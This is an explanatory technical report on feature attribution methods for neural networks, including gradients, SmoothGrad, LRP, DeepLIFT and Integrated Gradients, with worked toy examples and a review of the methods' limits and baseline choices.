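# Feature attribution methods for neural networks and their limits

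## What a feature attribution is and what people want from it

A feature attribution explains one output of a machine learning model by assigning a number to each feature of the input, such as each pixel of an image, column of a table, or word of a text. People usually take a positive number to mean that the feature raised the output, a negative number to mean that it lowered the output, and a number near zero to mean that it had little effect. Much attribution research studies when this interpretation is justified. Researchers compute the numbers by taking gradients, passing credit backward through the network, removing features, fitting a simpler model around the input, or using Shapley values from game theory.

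Feature attribution methods spread with large neural networks, whose millions of learned parameters nobody can read as reasons for a decision. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) connects these methods with the question of why a model made a particular decision. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that review covers, studies the internal mechanisms a network uses to handle a whole class of problems. Its researchers also use "feature" to mean a component inside the network, as in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026). In this report, a feature is always a part of the input.

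Feature attribution is old by the field's standards, but it is still the tool most people use. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had explained a model. Twenty-four of the answers included feature attribution, with 16 different techniques among them. They also had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three large machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Only 18% dealt with feature attribution, compared with 31% for concept-based explanations. Thirty-four volunteers are a small sample, but research interest seems to have shifted away from feature attribution faster than practice has.

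### The basic terms

We can write a model as a function f that takes a list of features x = (x1, …, xn) and returns one or more numbers. For example, a made-up loan model might be f(x1, x2) = 3·x1 − 2·x2 − 6, where x1 is the applicant's income and x2 is their debt, both in tens of thousands of dollars. An applicant who earns $60,000 and owes $50,000 gets 18 − 10 − 6 = 2.

That 2 is a logit, a raw score that a final step converts into a probability. Here the final step computes 1/(1 + e^−2), which gives the applicant about an 88% chance of approval. A logit of 0 would mean even odds.

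An attribution explains a single number, called the target score, which the user has to choose. An image classifier returns a logit for every class, and the "cat" and "dog" logits have different attributions for the same picture. A language model returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the usual target is the log-probability of one token.

A feature's score also depends on whether the output being explained is the logit or the probability. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates this with a model whose logit is x1 + x2. Both features start at 0, so the probability starts at 0.5. If x1 alone rises to 50, the probability rises to almost exactly 1, and x1 gets the whole increase of 0.5. If both features rise to 100, the probability is again almost exactly 1, but the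 two features split the increase, so x1 gets 0.25. Its score has halved although its value has doubled. On the logit, its score would have gone from 50 to 100, which is why Shrikumar and colleagues prefer to explain logits.

An attribution is a list of scores (a1, …, an), one per feature, for one prediction. Most methods also need a baseline, a reference input to compare with the input they explain. Suppose the average loan applicant earns $40,000 and owes $30,000, which gives a logit of 0. The first applicant's extra income relative to this baseline adds 3 × 2 = 6 to the logit, and the extra debt subtracts 2 × 2 = 4. The attribution is (6, −4), and its scores add up to 2, the difference between the two outputs. Researchers call this property completeness.

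In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) justify using a baseline by noting that people assign blame to a cause by imagining it absent. For image models, they use a black image to represent absence. A table of loan applicants has no such neutral row. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list common substitutes, including all zeros, the population mean and a sample from the training data. The choice of baseline changes the scores even when the model and the applicant stay the same. If the same applicant is compared with someone who also earns $60,000 but owes $30,000, income scores 0 and debt scores −4. Shrikumar and colleagues advise choosing a baseline by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?"

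A baseline can also be a distribution of inputs, in which case the model's output is compared with its average output over that distribution. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require from explanations under European data-protection law, gives an example about credit. The average score for "good credit" was 0.7 and one applicant scored 0.32, so that applicant's attributions had to total −0.38.

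The last basic term is the gradient, which gives, for each feature, the rate at which the target score changes when that feature moves slightly and the others stay fixed. The loan model is linear, so its gradient is just its coefficients, (3, −2), for every applicant. Another $10,000 of income always adds 3 to the logit. A neural network is nonlinear, so its gradient differs from one input to the next.

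### One prediction, a whole dataset, and the world

The scores (6, −4) are a local explanation because they apply to one applicant. A bank might instead want a global explanation, which shows which features matter most across all its applicants. Analysts often rank features globally by averaging the absolute values of their local scores over a dataset. This discards the signs, so the ranking doesn't show whether a feature raised or lowered the model's output.

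Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, give an example from the documentation of SHAP, a popular attribution method based on Shapley values. They simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription service and trained a model to predict who would renew. The global ranking put discounts, advertising and reported bugs at the top, which looks sensible. But the local scores unexpectedly showed that customers who reported more bugs had a higher predicted chance of renewing, and customers with bigger discounts had a lower one.

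Dillon and colleagues wrote the simulation, so they know the true effects. Reporting a bug does not affect renewal, and running into one makes renewal less likely, which means that shipping more bugs would not help the company. But customers who need the product use it more, meet more bugs, report more of them and renew anyway. The model had learned this real correlation between bugs and renewal, and SHAP displayed it correctly. Discounts had negative scores, although their true effect was slightly positive, because sales staff offer them to lukewarm customers.

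This can also happen without a hidden cause like customers' need for the product. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a glucose test for diabetes. The glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrates eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. Breakfast and diabetes are independent, yet a high carbohydrate intake gets a negative Shapley value, as if a large breakfast protected against the disease. A reading of 129 is equally typical of a healthy patient who ate 110 units (85 + 44) and a diabetic patient who ate 10 (85 + 4 + 40). So once the reading is known, a larger breakfast explains more of it, and diabetes becomes less likely.

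Martin and Haufe conclude that attributions computed from data alone are unreliable both for scientific discovery and for checking models, and they propose a version of Shapley values that also uses a causal diagram. Their conclusion seems right for discovery but is less clearly right for checking models. At a fixed glucose reading, a good predictor's estimate of diabetes risk falls as breakfast size increases, and a negative score for breakfast size accurately describes this.

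In all these cases, the mistake is to treat a score as a fact about customers or patients. Attributions can also mislead users about the model itself, and carefully avoiding causal language does not prevent this.

### The questions users bring

Most people want the scores for some further purpose. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 20 of the 34 respondents wanted to understand patterns in their data, 20 wanted to increase trust and 18 wanted to debug a model (they could pick several goals). Only three mentioned regulation. Goals this broad are hard to test. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) replaces them with narrower questions that have definite answers. Each is about the model's local behaviour, meaning what it would output if one feature moved within a stated distance of its current value while the others stayed fixed.

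The simplest thing people want to know from a feature attribution is whether the output depends on the feature at all. If moving the feature by up to the stated distance never changes the output, the output does not depend on it.

Users often also need to know whether increasing a feature would raise or lower the model's output. A rejected loan applicant, for example, wants to know whether a higher credit score would help. Researchers call the search for a change that would help recourse. Bilodeau and colleagues make the question precise by comparing the model's average output over slightly higher values of the feature with its average over slightly lower ones.

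A third worry is that the model relies on a spurious feature, one it should ignore. Their example is a watermark on an X-ray that affects the predicted probability of disease. This is again the question of dependence, with the added human judgement that the watermark should not matter. Attributions do reveal possible spurious features. Sundararajan and colleagues applied their method to a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, and found that the word "charles" acted as a trigger for the yes/no type.

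A feature can have a positive score even when raising it would lower the output, and a zero score even when changing it would make a difference. Both happen in the loan model. An applicant who owes only $10,000, against an average of $30,000, gets a debt score of −2 × (1 − 3) = +4, but borrowing more would still hurt. Income scored 0 against the baseline with equal income, but a raise would still help. In a linear model, the user can sometimes recover the true slope by dividing the score by the feature's difference from the baseline. For debt, this gives +4 / −2 = −2, which is correct, but for income it gives zero divided by zero, so the score is no help. With neural networks this method fails, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a large family of methods, including SHAP, no way of reading the scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing.

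Researchers draw such inferences in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study by Liu and colleagues, who built a tool called Trial Pathfinder to re-create completed lung cancer trials from patient records. The features are the trial's eligibility criteria, such as a limit on a laboratory result. The output is a hazard ratio, the death rate of treated patients relative to a comparison group, rather than a neural network's prediction. *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* describes the Shapley value of a criterion as the average change in the hazard ratio from adding that criterion, over all combinations of the others. Liu and colleagues took values close to zero to indicate "eligibility criteria that had no effect on the hazard ratio".

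A criterion whose average effect is close to zero can still matter a good deal in a trial with one particular set of rules, because it may raise the ratio in some combinations and lower it in others. According to *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design*, relaxing the criteria in simulations doubled the number of patients who could have enrolled and lowered the relative risk by 0.05. But that result is for the relaxed criteria taken together, so we can't tell from it what any single criterion does.

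Users would have trouble catching a mistake like this. Of the 34 people whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 15 did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 8 had either assumed that their explanations matched the model or never tested whether they did. Even so, 26 found explanations at least moderately helpful. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), only 4 of 15 experts on language applications, who mostly used attribution methods, said that their methods met their goals.

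### An example to divide

Linear models are too easy to separate the methods, because nearly all of them agree there once they share a baseline. A slightly harder function is enough to make them disagree, and it is small enough to work through by hand:

f(x1, x2) = min(x1, x2)

If x1 is the number of left gloves and x2 is the number of right gloves, f counts the complete pairs. A neural network can represent f exactly with one ReLU, a unit that passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. This works because min(x1, x2) = x1 − max(0, x1 − x2). Shrikumar and colleagues use the same construction to compare attribution methods.

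At the baseline (0, 0), the output is 0. At the input (2, 1), it is 2 − max(0, 1) = 1, since two left gloves and one right glove make one pair. A complete attribution has to split this increase of 1 between x1 and x2.

Suppose a function counts the pairs that can be made from a set of gloves. Given two left gloves and one right glove, it outputs 1. How should that 1 be divided between the left and right gloves? It could all go to the right glove, because a second right glove would add another pair, whereas a third left glove would add nothing. It could also be split equally, since a pair takes one of each. Perhaps the left gloves should even get a negative share, since one of them is unused. Sundararajan and colleagues applied two attribution methods to this function at another input, got two different divisions, and called it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either.

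## Gradients and rules for passing credit backward

The simplest attribution is the gradient. In the glove example, the input (2, 1) has fewer right gloves than left ones, so near that point the output equals x2 and the gradient is (0, 1).

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied this idea to deep image classifiers. They began with a linear classifier, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but near any one image it is approximately linear, with the gradient as its weights. For each pixel, they took the gradient's largest absolute value across the colour channels and displayed the results as a picture, which they called a saliency map.

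Backpropagation computes the gradient by working back from the class score to the pixels, multiplying the derivatives of successive layers. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the weights. One forward and one backward pass give a score for every pixel, whereas removing pixels one at a time would take a forward pass for each.

Large gradients tend to cluster around the object. Simonyan and colleagues used their maps, together with colour segmentation, to draw boxes around objects in a public competition. Although their network was trained only on image labels, not boxes, its error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner. This is decent evidence that the maps contain information about the object's location, but weaker evidence that the network relied on the brightest pixels.

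The numbers in a gradient are also rates, not shares of the output, so they do not add up to anything useful.

### Why the gradient of a single logit can mislead

Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the logit rather than the probability because a class's probability can rise merely when the other classes' logits fall. Srinivas and Fleuret showed a drawback of that choice in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2021). Classifiers turn logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

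Training on probabilities does not fully determine the gradients of single logits. Suppose someone adds 100 times the brightness of one corner pixel to both the "cat" and the "dog" logit of a two-class network. The probabilities stay the same for every image, so the accuracy and training loss don't change either. But the gradient of the cat logit is now large at the corner pixel, even though that pixel has no influence on the network's choice between cat and dog.

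This problem is easy to avoid by taking the gradient of a log-probability or of the difference between two logits, since neither changes when the same term is added to every logit. Shrikumar and colleagues, who prefer to explain logits, suggest subtracting the average contribution over all classes, which also cancels the shared term in a gradient.

### Input times gradient, and saturation

Input times gradient multiplies each feature's slope by its value, which turns the rate into a contribution. For the loan applicant who earns $60,000 and owes $50,000, it gives (3 × 6, −2 × 5) = (18, −10). These contributions add up to 8, the difference between the applicant's logit of 2 and the logit of −6 for someone with no income and no debt. The method therefore has a built-in baseline of all zeros. For the gloves, it gives (0 × 2, 1 × 1) = (0, 1), the same as the gradient.

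The zero baseline causes problems in images. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that if black is encoded as 0, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier recognises the ball correctly. Multiplying the gradient by the input can also copy edges from the photograph into the map, making it look sharper even if the gradient has no edges there.

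The gradient and input times gradient both fail when a function saturates, or levels off. For example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so both methods give x an attribution of 0, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1.

A gradient of 0 correctly describes the effect of a small change to x, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient succeeds at sufficiently local questions of this kind. But 0 is the wrong answer to the question of how much x has contributed compared with the baseline. Integrated Gradients addresses that question by averaging the slope along a path from the baseline to the input.

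Removing features one at a time doesn't always help either. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network whose output rises with x1 + x2 until the sum reaches 1 and then stays constant. At (1, 1), both slopes are 0, and setting either feature to 0 on its own leaves the output unchanged.

Input times gradient can also be far too large. The function ReLU(x − 10) is 0 until x reaches 10. At x = 10.01, the output is 0.01 but the slope is 1, so x gets a score of 10.01. Just below x = 10, the score is 0. Shrikumar and colleagues saw a similar jump in a network trained to detect short patterns they had inserted into simulated DNA sequences. Input times gradient changed abruptly at a certain strength of match and gave some weak matches too much importance.

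### Noisy gradients and SmoothGrad

Raw saliency maps usually look speckled, with many bright pixels that have no obvious connection to the object. Smilkov and colleagues favour the explanation that the slope fluctuates sharply with tiny changes to the image, though they also consider that the network may really depend on scattered pixels. They gradually altered one image in a random direction, by so little that a person could not see the difference and the network still classified it correctly. The slopes for a single pixel still changed a great deal along the way.

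Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the input several times and averages the gradients:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ ∇f(x + εj), for j = 1, …, n

Here ∇f is the gradient, and each εj is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. With many samples, the result approaches the gradient of a blurred version of f, whose value at each point is a weighted average of f over nearby points. Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range usually worked well, and that the maps changed little after 50 samples. With 50 samples, SmoothGrad takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient.

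The noise level also sets the size of the neighbourhood over which SmoothGrad averages gradients, so two noise levels can give different attributions that are both correct averages. At the glove input (2, 1), noise with σ = 0.1 almost never makes left gloves the scarce kind, so SmoothGrad gives (0, 1). With σ = 1, left gloves become scarce about 24% of the time, and SmoothGrad gives roughly (0.24, 0.76).

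The original paper's evidence for SmoothGrad is visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and judged its maps consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. They acknowledged that they had no ground truth, so the cleaner maps may be better explanations or may just be blurrier. The averaging also adds some noise, because some samples fall outside the range of valid pixel values. *AdaptGrad* (2024) puts the share of this added noise at up to 12.6%.

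### Guided backpropagation

Another family of methods changes the backward pass. In ordinary backpropagation, a ReLU passes the backward signal on if its input was positive during the forward pass and blocks it otherwise. The deconvolutional network, an earlier visualisation method, instead blocks the backward signal if it is negative. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) combined the two rules in guided backpropagation, which passes the signal only if both the forward input and the backward signal are positive.

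Springenberg and colleagues wanted to see what individual units in a network respond to, and their images were much sharper than those from earlier methods. They also stated that the result is not a true gradient. Their method discards negative signals, so it can miss features that lower the output.

Guided backpropagation can give opposite explanations for two networks whose outputs are identical everywhere, as the glove function shows. In x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2), the ReLU enters with a minus sign, so the signal that reaches it is −1 and guided backpropagation discards it. Only the direct connection to x1 remains, and the scores are (1, 0). All the credit goes to the left gloves, although there is one to spare. If we write the same function as x2 − ReLU(x2 − x1), guided backpropagation gives (0, 1). The gradient is (0, 1) for both networks.

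In the DNA simulation, Shrikumar and colleagues found that guided backpropagation multiplied by the input gave positive scores to one pattern on a task that depended only on another.

To explain why the pictures look so good, Nie, Zhang and Patel analysed a simple convolutional network with random weights in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018). They proved that guided backpropagation and the deconvolutional network largely reconstruct the input image in this network. They attributed this to the combination of blocked negative signals and the local connections of convolutional networks. The plain gradient does not block negative signals and avoids the problem. Weight-randomisation tests support this result. According to Bau Lab's course notes, *Week 7*, guided backpropagation produces similar pictures for trained and random networks,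 while the plain gradient does not.

A partial copy of a photograph keeps its crisp edges and recognisable object, so judging these methods by eye favours the ones that reveal least about the network.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the whole output and divides it among the units of each layer below in turn, down to the input. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, call the amount assigned to a unit its relevance. Their basic rule divides a unit's relevance among the units in the layer below in proportion to what each contributed to that unit during the forward pass.

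Suppose unit i has activation ai and sends it to unit k through a connection of weight wik. Its contribution is ai·wik. If unit k has relevance Rk, then unit i receives

Ri←k = Rk · ai·wik / Σh ah·whk

where h runs over all the units that feed into k. If k has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 3 and −1, their total is 2. The first input receives 6 × 3/2 = 9 and the second receives 6 × (−1)/2 = −3.

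This rule conserves total relevance. The fractions for all the inputs of k add up to 1, so together those inputs receive Rk. Each lower unit adds up what it receives from all the units above it, so the two layers have the same total relevance. Repeating the step down to the input gives scores that add up to f(x).

In practice, some relevance is lost. When contributions nearly cancel, the shares become very large. If the contributions had been 3 and −2.99, their total would be 0.01 and the shares would be 1,800 and −1,794. Implementations therefore add a small number to the denominator, which keeps the shares smaller but absorbs some relevance. The network's constant terms, called biases, also receive some relevance, which is not assigned to any feature.

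Conservation alone does not make an attribution sensible, as Bach and colleagues show with a deliberately bad rule that divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. In the loan model, income contributes 18, debt contributes −10, and the output is 2. The rule gives income 2 × 18/28 ≈ 1.29 and debt 2 × 10/28 ≈ 0.71. The scores sum to the output, but debt appears to have helped the applicant.

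Sarpong and Commey note that, for ReLU networks without biases, the proportional rule is the same as input times gradient, apart from the effect of the stabilising number. The activation of an active ReLU without a bias equals the denominator of the rule, so the ratio of a unit's relevance to its activation passes down through the weights just as a gradient does. In the gloves example, the rule again gives (0, 1), and it also fails on saturated functions.

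Many versions of LRP change the basic rule to get steadier or cleaner maps, often by passing relevance only through positive contributions. In *When Explanations Lie* (2020), Sixt, Granz and Landgraf found that this can lose most of the information about where the relevance started, which is a serious problem. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes two thirds of its relevance straight down and one third across to the other side. If all the relevance starts on the left, the split between left and right is 0.67 to 0.33 after one layer, 0.56 to 0.44 after two and 0.52 to 0.48 after three. If it all starts on the right, the split after three layers is 0.48 to 0.52. The total relevance stays the same at every layer, but the two final splits are so similar that they barely indicate which side it started on.

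Real networks have many more units, but repeated positive weighting has the same effect. Sixt and colleagues tested many methods, including variants of LRP, guided backpropagation and the deconvolutional network, and found that the resulting maps were largely independent of the later layers' weights. Much of the separation between classes happens in those layers, so the maps for "cat" and "dog" can look nearly the same. DeepLIFT was the exception among the modified rules they tested. Their argument does not apply to the plain gradient or to the basic proportional rule, in which positive and negative terms can cancel.

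### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, compares every unit's activation with its activation on a baseline input. Its Rescale rule replaces the slope of a ReLU with the ratio of the change in the ReLU's output to the change in its input. DeepLIFT then multiplies these ratios backward through the network, as backpropagation does with derivatives.

This solves the saturation example. As x rises from 0 to 2 in f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the input to the ReLU falls by 2, from 1 to −1, and its output falls by 1, from 1 to 0. The ratio is 1/2, even though the slope at x = 2 is 0. The two minus signs in the function cancel, so the overall ratio for x is also 1/2, and x scores 2 × 1/2 = 1, the full increase in f.

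The Rescale rule again gives an attribution of (0, 1) for the gloves. Between (0, 0) and (2, 1), the input and output of the ReLU in x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2) both rise from 0 to 1, so the ratio of their changes is 1. The left gloves get +2 from the direct connection and −2 through the ReLU, for a total of 0. The right gloves get +1 through the ReLU.

Shrikumar and colleagues call this result misleading because both inputs matter to a minimum. Their alternative, RevealCancel, treats the positive and negative inputs of the ReLU separately and averages each one's effect when added first and when added second. Here the positive input is 2, from the left gloves, and the negative input is −1, from the right gloves. Adding the positive input raises the ReLU's output by 2 if it comes first and by 1 if it comes second, an average of 1.5. Adding the negative input has no effect if it comes first and lowers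 the output by 1 if it comes second, an average of −0.5. The left gloves therefore get 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the right gloves get 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5.

Averaging over orders is the idea behind Shapley values, which RevealCancel applies to one unit at a time. Once the activations for the input and the baseline have been computed, the rule needs only one backward pass. In a test on handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues used attribution scores to choose up to 20% of an image's pixels to erase, to try to make a network classify the image as a different digit. Erasing pixels based on RevealCancel scores was more effective than using scores from the other backward methods. On the DNA task, however, using RevealCancel in every layer added noise, and combining it with the Rescale rule gave the best results.

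### Rules for transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, need further rules because the proportional rule was designed for connections with fixed weights. In a transformer's attention layers, each token's new representation is a weighted average of "value" vectors from the tokens it can draw on. A softmax computes the weights from products of two other sets of vectors, called queries and keys. The network therefore multiplies weights and values that both depend on the input.

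One solution is to treat the attention weights as constants and send all the relevance through the values. This method, CP-LRP, leaves out how the input determined which tokens received attention. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, include that part. When two quantities multiply, AttnLRP gives half the relevance to each. It then passes the attention weights' half back through the softmax. If a softmax input zi produces the weight ai, and that weight has relevance Ri, then zi receives

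zi · (Ri − ai · Σj Rj)

which is input times gradient applied to the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on models including LLaMa 2 and Mixtral 8x7b and found it more faithful than the alternatives, at a cost similar to a single backward pass. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients did poorly on the same large transformers.

Splitting the credit for a product equally between its two factors makes the scores depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the product of 2, 3 and 4, which is 24. If the network multiplies 2 and 3 first, the 4 gets 12 and the others get 6 each. If it multiplies 3 and 4 first, the 2 gets 12 and the others get 6 each. The function is the same in both cases, and setting any one of the numbers to 0 reduces the product to 0.

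You et al. also compared both methods' scores with the effect of removing each token in BERT, an older language model, on two text classification datasets. CP-LRP's scores matched these effects more closely than AttnLRP's did, even though AttnLRP does better on tests that add or delete tokens in order of their scores. I would not treat either test as decisive, since removing single tokens has the saturation problem described earlier.

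According to *Revisiting LRP*, existing LRP methods for transformers, including AttnLRP, break conservation because they overlook the positional encoding, which gives the network information about word order.

### Second derivatives for language models

A recent attempt to deal with saturation uses curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, score each earlier token by its effect on a language model's next token:

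score = M · (β·S + γ·I)

M is the token's share of the attention flow that ends at the predicted position. S measures the second derivatives of the next token's log-probability with respect to the earlier token's vector. I measures how much the model's predicted distribution changes when a mask replaces the token. The weights β and γ are both 0.5 in the main experiments. All parts are non-negative, so a HETA score cannot show whether a token made the prediction more or less likely.

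Curvature only partly solves the problem of near-zero slopes. At x = 2, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is flat, so its second derivative is 0 too. Pramanik and colleagues illustrate the problem with a smooth function, log(1 + e^z), whose slope is tiny when z is very negative. But its curvature is just as small there. At z = −10, both are about 0.000045. Curvature helps where the slope is near zero but about to change, such as at the bottom of a valley. On a long plateau, the attribution has to come from the masking term.

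On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, HETA's reported score on a test with long-range word relations was 10.3, compared with 2.05 for the next best method. The test perturbs tokens according to their attribution scores and measures the change in the model's output, which is close to what HETA's masking term already measures. Still, removing any of HETA's three parts made the results worse, so the curvature term does seem to contribute.

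A second test subtracts the attribution given to an irrelevant passage from the attribution given to the passage with the answer. Its results are harder to interpret because HETA's reported scores reach 5.10, although the stated definition does not allow a score above 1. HETA also takes a lot of time and memory. For a model with 70 billion parameters, Pramanik and colleagues computed second derivatives in only the last six layers.

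### Gradients as a ranking of network components

Researchers also use gradients to decide which parts of a network matter, for example when pruning it. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, tested this on small transformers trained to reverse or sort lists of numbers. Ye ranked each transformer's 20 components (16 attention heads and 4 other blocks) by the gradient of the training loss with respect to their weights, then by how much accuracy fell when each one was disabled. These gradients are for weights rather than input features, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about attribution.

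The two rankings agreed fairly well for reversing, with an average correlation of 0.72, but poorly for sorting, where the average was 0.27. In one of the ten sorting networks, the correlation was −0.18. Gradients tended to rank early components too high and late ones too low.

Ye attributes the disagreement to redundancy. Disabling one of the overrated components in a sorting network reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, but disabling them together reduced it by 43.8. The components could compensate for one another's loss, so the single-component test underestimated them. When Ye disabled the top two components of each kind in the sorting networks, accuracy fell by 25.4 points for the supposedly overrated ones and only 13.9 for the underrated ones. For sorting, at least, part of the disagreement comes from the single-component test rather than the gradient.

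## Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients uses a feature's slope at every point between the baseline and the input, not just at the input. Sundararajan and colleagues draw a straight line from the baseline b to the input x. A number α gives the position on the line, so the point b + α(x − b) is the baseline when α = 0, the input when α = 1, and halfway between them when α = 0.5. The score of feature i is

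IGi(x) = (xi − bi) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xi dα

The integral is the average slope of f with respect to feature i along the line. Multiplying it by the change in that feature gives the feature's contribution.

Integrated gradients fixes the saturation example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where the gradient at x = 2 gave a score of 0. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 1/2, so the score is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which equals the full increase in the output. A user who sees only this score can't tell that raising x further would leave the output unchanged.

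### Why the scores add up

Let g(α) = f(b + α(x − b)) be the model's output at position α. As α increases, feature i moves at the constant rate xi − bi. By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate

g′(α) = Σi (xi − bi) · ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xi

The fundamental theorem of calculus states that integrating a rate of change gives the total change. So

f(x) − f(b) = g(1) − g(0) = ∫₀¹ g′(α) dα = Σi IGi(x)

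where the last step integrates each term of the sum separately. This is completeness, and it holds for any baseline.

The proof holds for functions with kinks, like those of a ReLU, because a single point without a slope adds nothing to an integral. It fails if the output jumps somewhere along the line, because the jump is part of f(x) − f(b) but is not included in the integral of the slopes.

### Computing the integral

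Nobody can solve this integral exactly for a large network, so software replaces it with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IGi(x) ≈ (xi − bi) · (1/m) · Σk ∂f(b + (k/m)(x − b))/∂xi, for k = 1, …, m

With one step and a zero baseline, integrated gradients is the same as input times gradient. In the saturation example, one step gives a score of 0, five steps give 0.8 and 25 steps give 0.96.

Each step needs its own gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the true difference in output, though a translation network took 100 to 1,000. They advise users to compare the two and add steps if the gap is too large.

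This check is useful, but it can miss errors in individual features' scores. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that, for smooth models, the gap equals the numerical error in the integral of g′. This is the error in the sum of the scores, so errors in individual scores can cancel. If one feature's score is 0.3 too high and another's is 0.3 too low, the gap is zero. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) therefore treats the gap as a lower bound on the error in the scores.

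The number of steps needed varies a lot between models. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) reports a gap below 1% even at the smallest number of steps in an experiment on 1,012 images. For a language model, *XU-RS* (2026) used 512 steps for most of its 128 baselines and 2,048 for the other five. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), a study of models that take both text and images, used only 8 steps and described its scores as complete. The integral is complete, but an 8-step sum can be far off.

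### The baseline as part of the question

The glove function f(x1, x2) = min(x1, x2) shows how much the attributions depend on the baseline. The input is again (2, 1), and the output is 1.

Every point on the line from the baseline (0, 0), such as (1, 0.5), has twice as many left gloves as right ones. Right gloves are therefore scarce along the whole line, so the gradient stays at (0, 1) and the attribution is (0, 1).

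At the baseline (0, 1), with no left gloves and one right glove, the output is also 0, so there is still an increase of 1 to divide. Along this line, the number of left gloves rises from 0 to 2 while the number of right gloves stays at 1. The output rises with the number of left gloves until that number reaches 1, then stays flat. The average slope for left gloves is therefore 1/2, which multiplied by their change of 2 gives an attribution of 1. The number of right gloves doesn't change, so the full attribution is (1, 0).

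All the credit has moved from the right gloves to the left ones, although the function, the input and the total are the same. Both attributions are correct, but the first compares the gloves with an empty drawer and the second with a drawer that already holds a right glove. Both also pass the completeness check, so the user has to choose between them by deciding which comparison they care about.

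### Baselines for images and tables

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has an output near zero and contains no signal. A near-zero output is not enough on its own, because someone could subtly alter a picture of a microscope until its "elephant" score is zero. If that picture were the baseline, the attributions would partly reflect the altered microscope. A black image meets both conditions for most image classifiers.

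As with input times gradient, a black baseline gives black objects a score of 0. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that baselines of other colours do the same to objects that match them. The problem can be worse with tabular data. Suppose a medical model has learned that low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient's level is 0, which would be fatal. With a baseline of all zeros, integrated gradients attributes none of the predicted risk to blood sugar.

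Sturmfels and colleagues compare several alternatives:

- A blurred copy of the image removes detail without choosing a colour. But pixels that resemble their neighbours barely change when blurred, so this baseline favours edges and fine texture.
- The valid image furthest from the input gives every pixel some distance to move. It also contains a great deal of information about the input, so it is a poor stand-in for missing information.
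- Random noise avoids a fixed colour, but some of its pixels will match the input by chance. Averaging over many noise images reduces this problem.
- Real training examples can also serve as baselines. This method, called expected gradients, averages the attributions over many examples.

Averaging over baselines still requires choosing which baselines to compare the input against. In the glove example, an equal mixture of the two baselines gives (0.5, 0.5), which is the average of the attributions from two different comparisons. Expected gradients also requires more samples than a single-baseline calculation for its attributions to sum equally close to the correct total.

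To compare the baselines, Sturmfels and colleagues took 1,000 correctly classified images, replaced the highest-scoring pixels and measured how far the logit fell. Baselines drawn from training examples or uniform noise did better than most of the others. The blurred baseline also did well, especially when the test replaced pixels with blurred ones. A removal test may favour baselines that use the same replacement for missing pixels as the test does. Sturmfels and colleagues did not name a best baseline.

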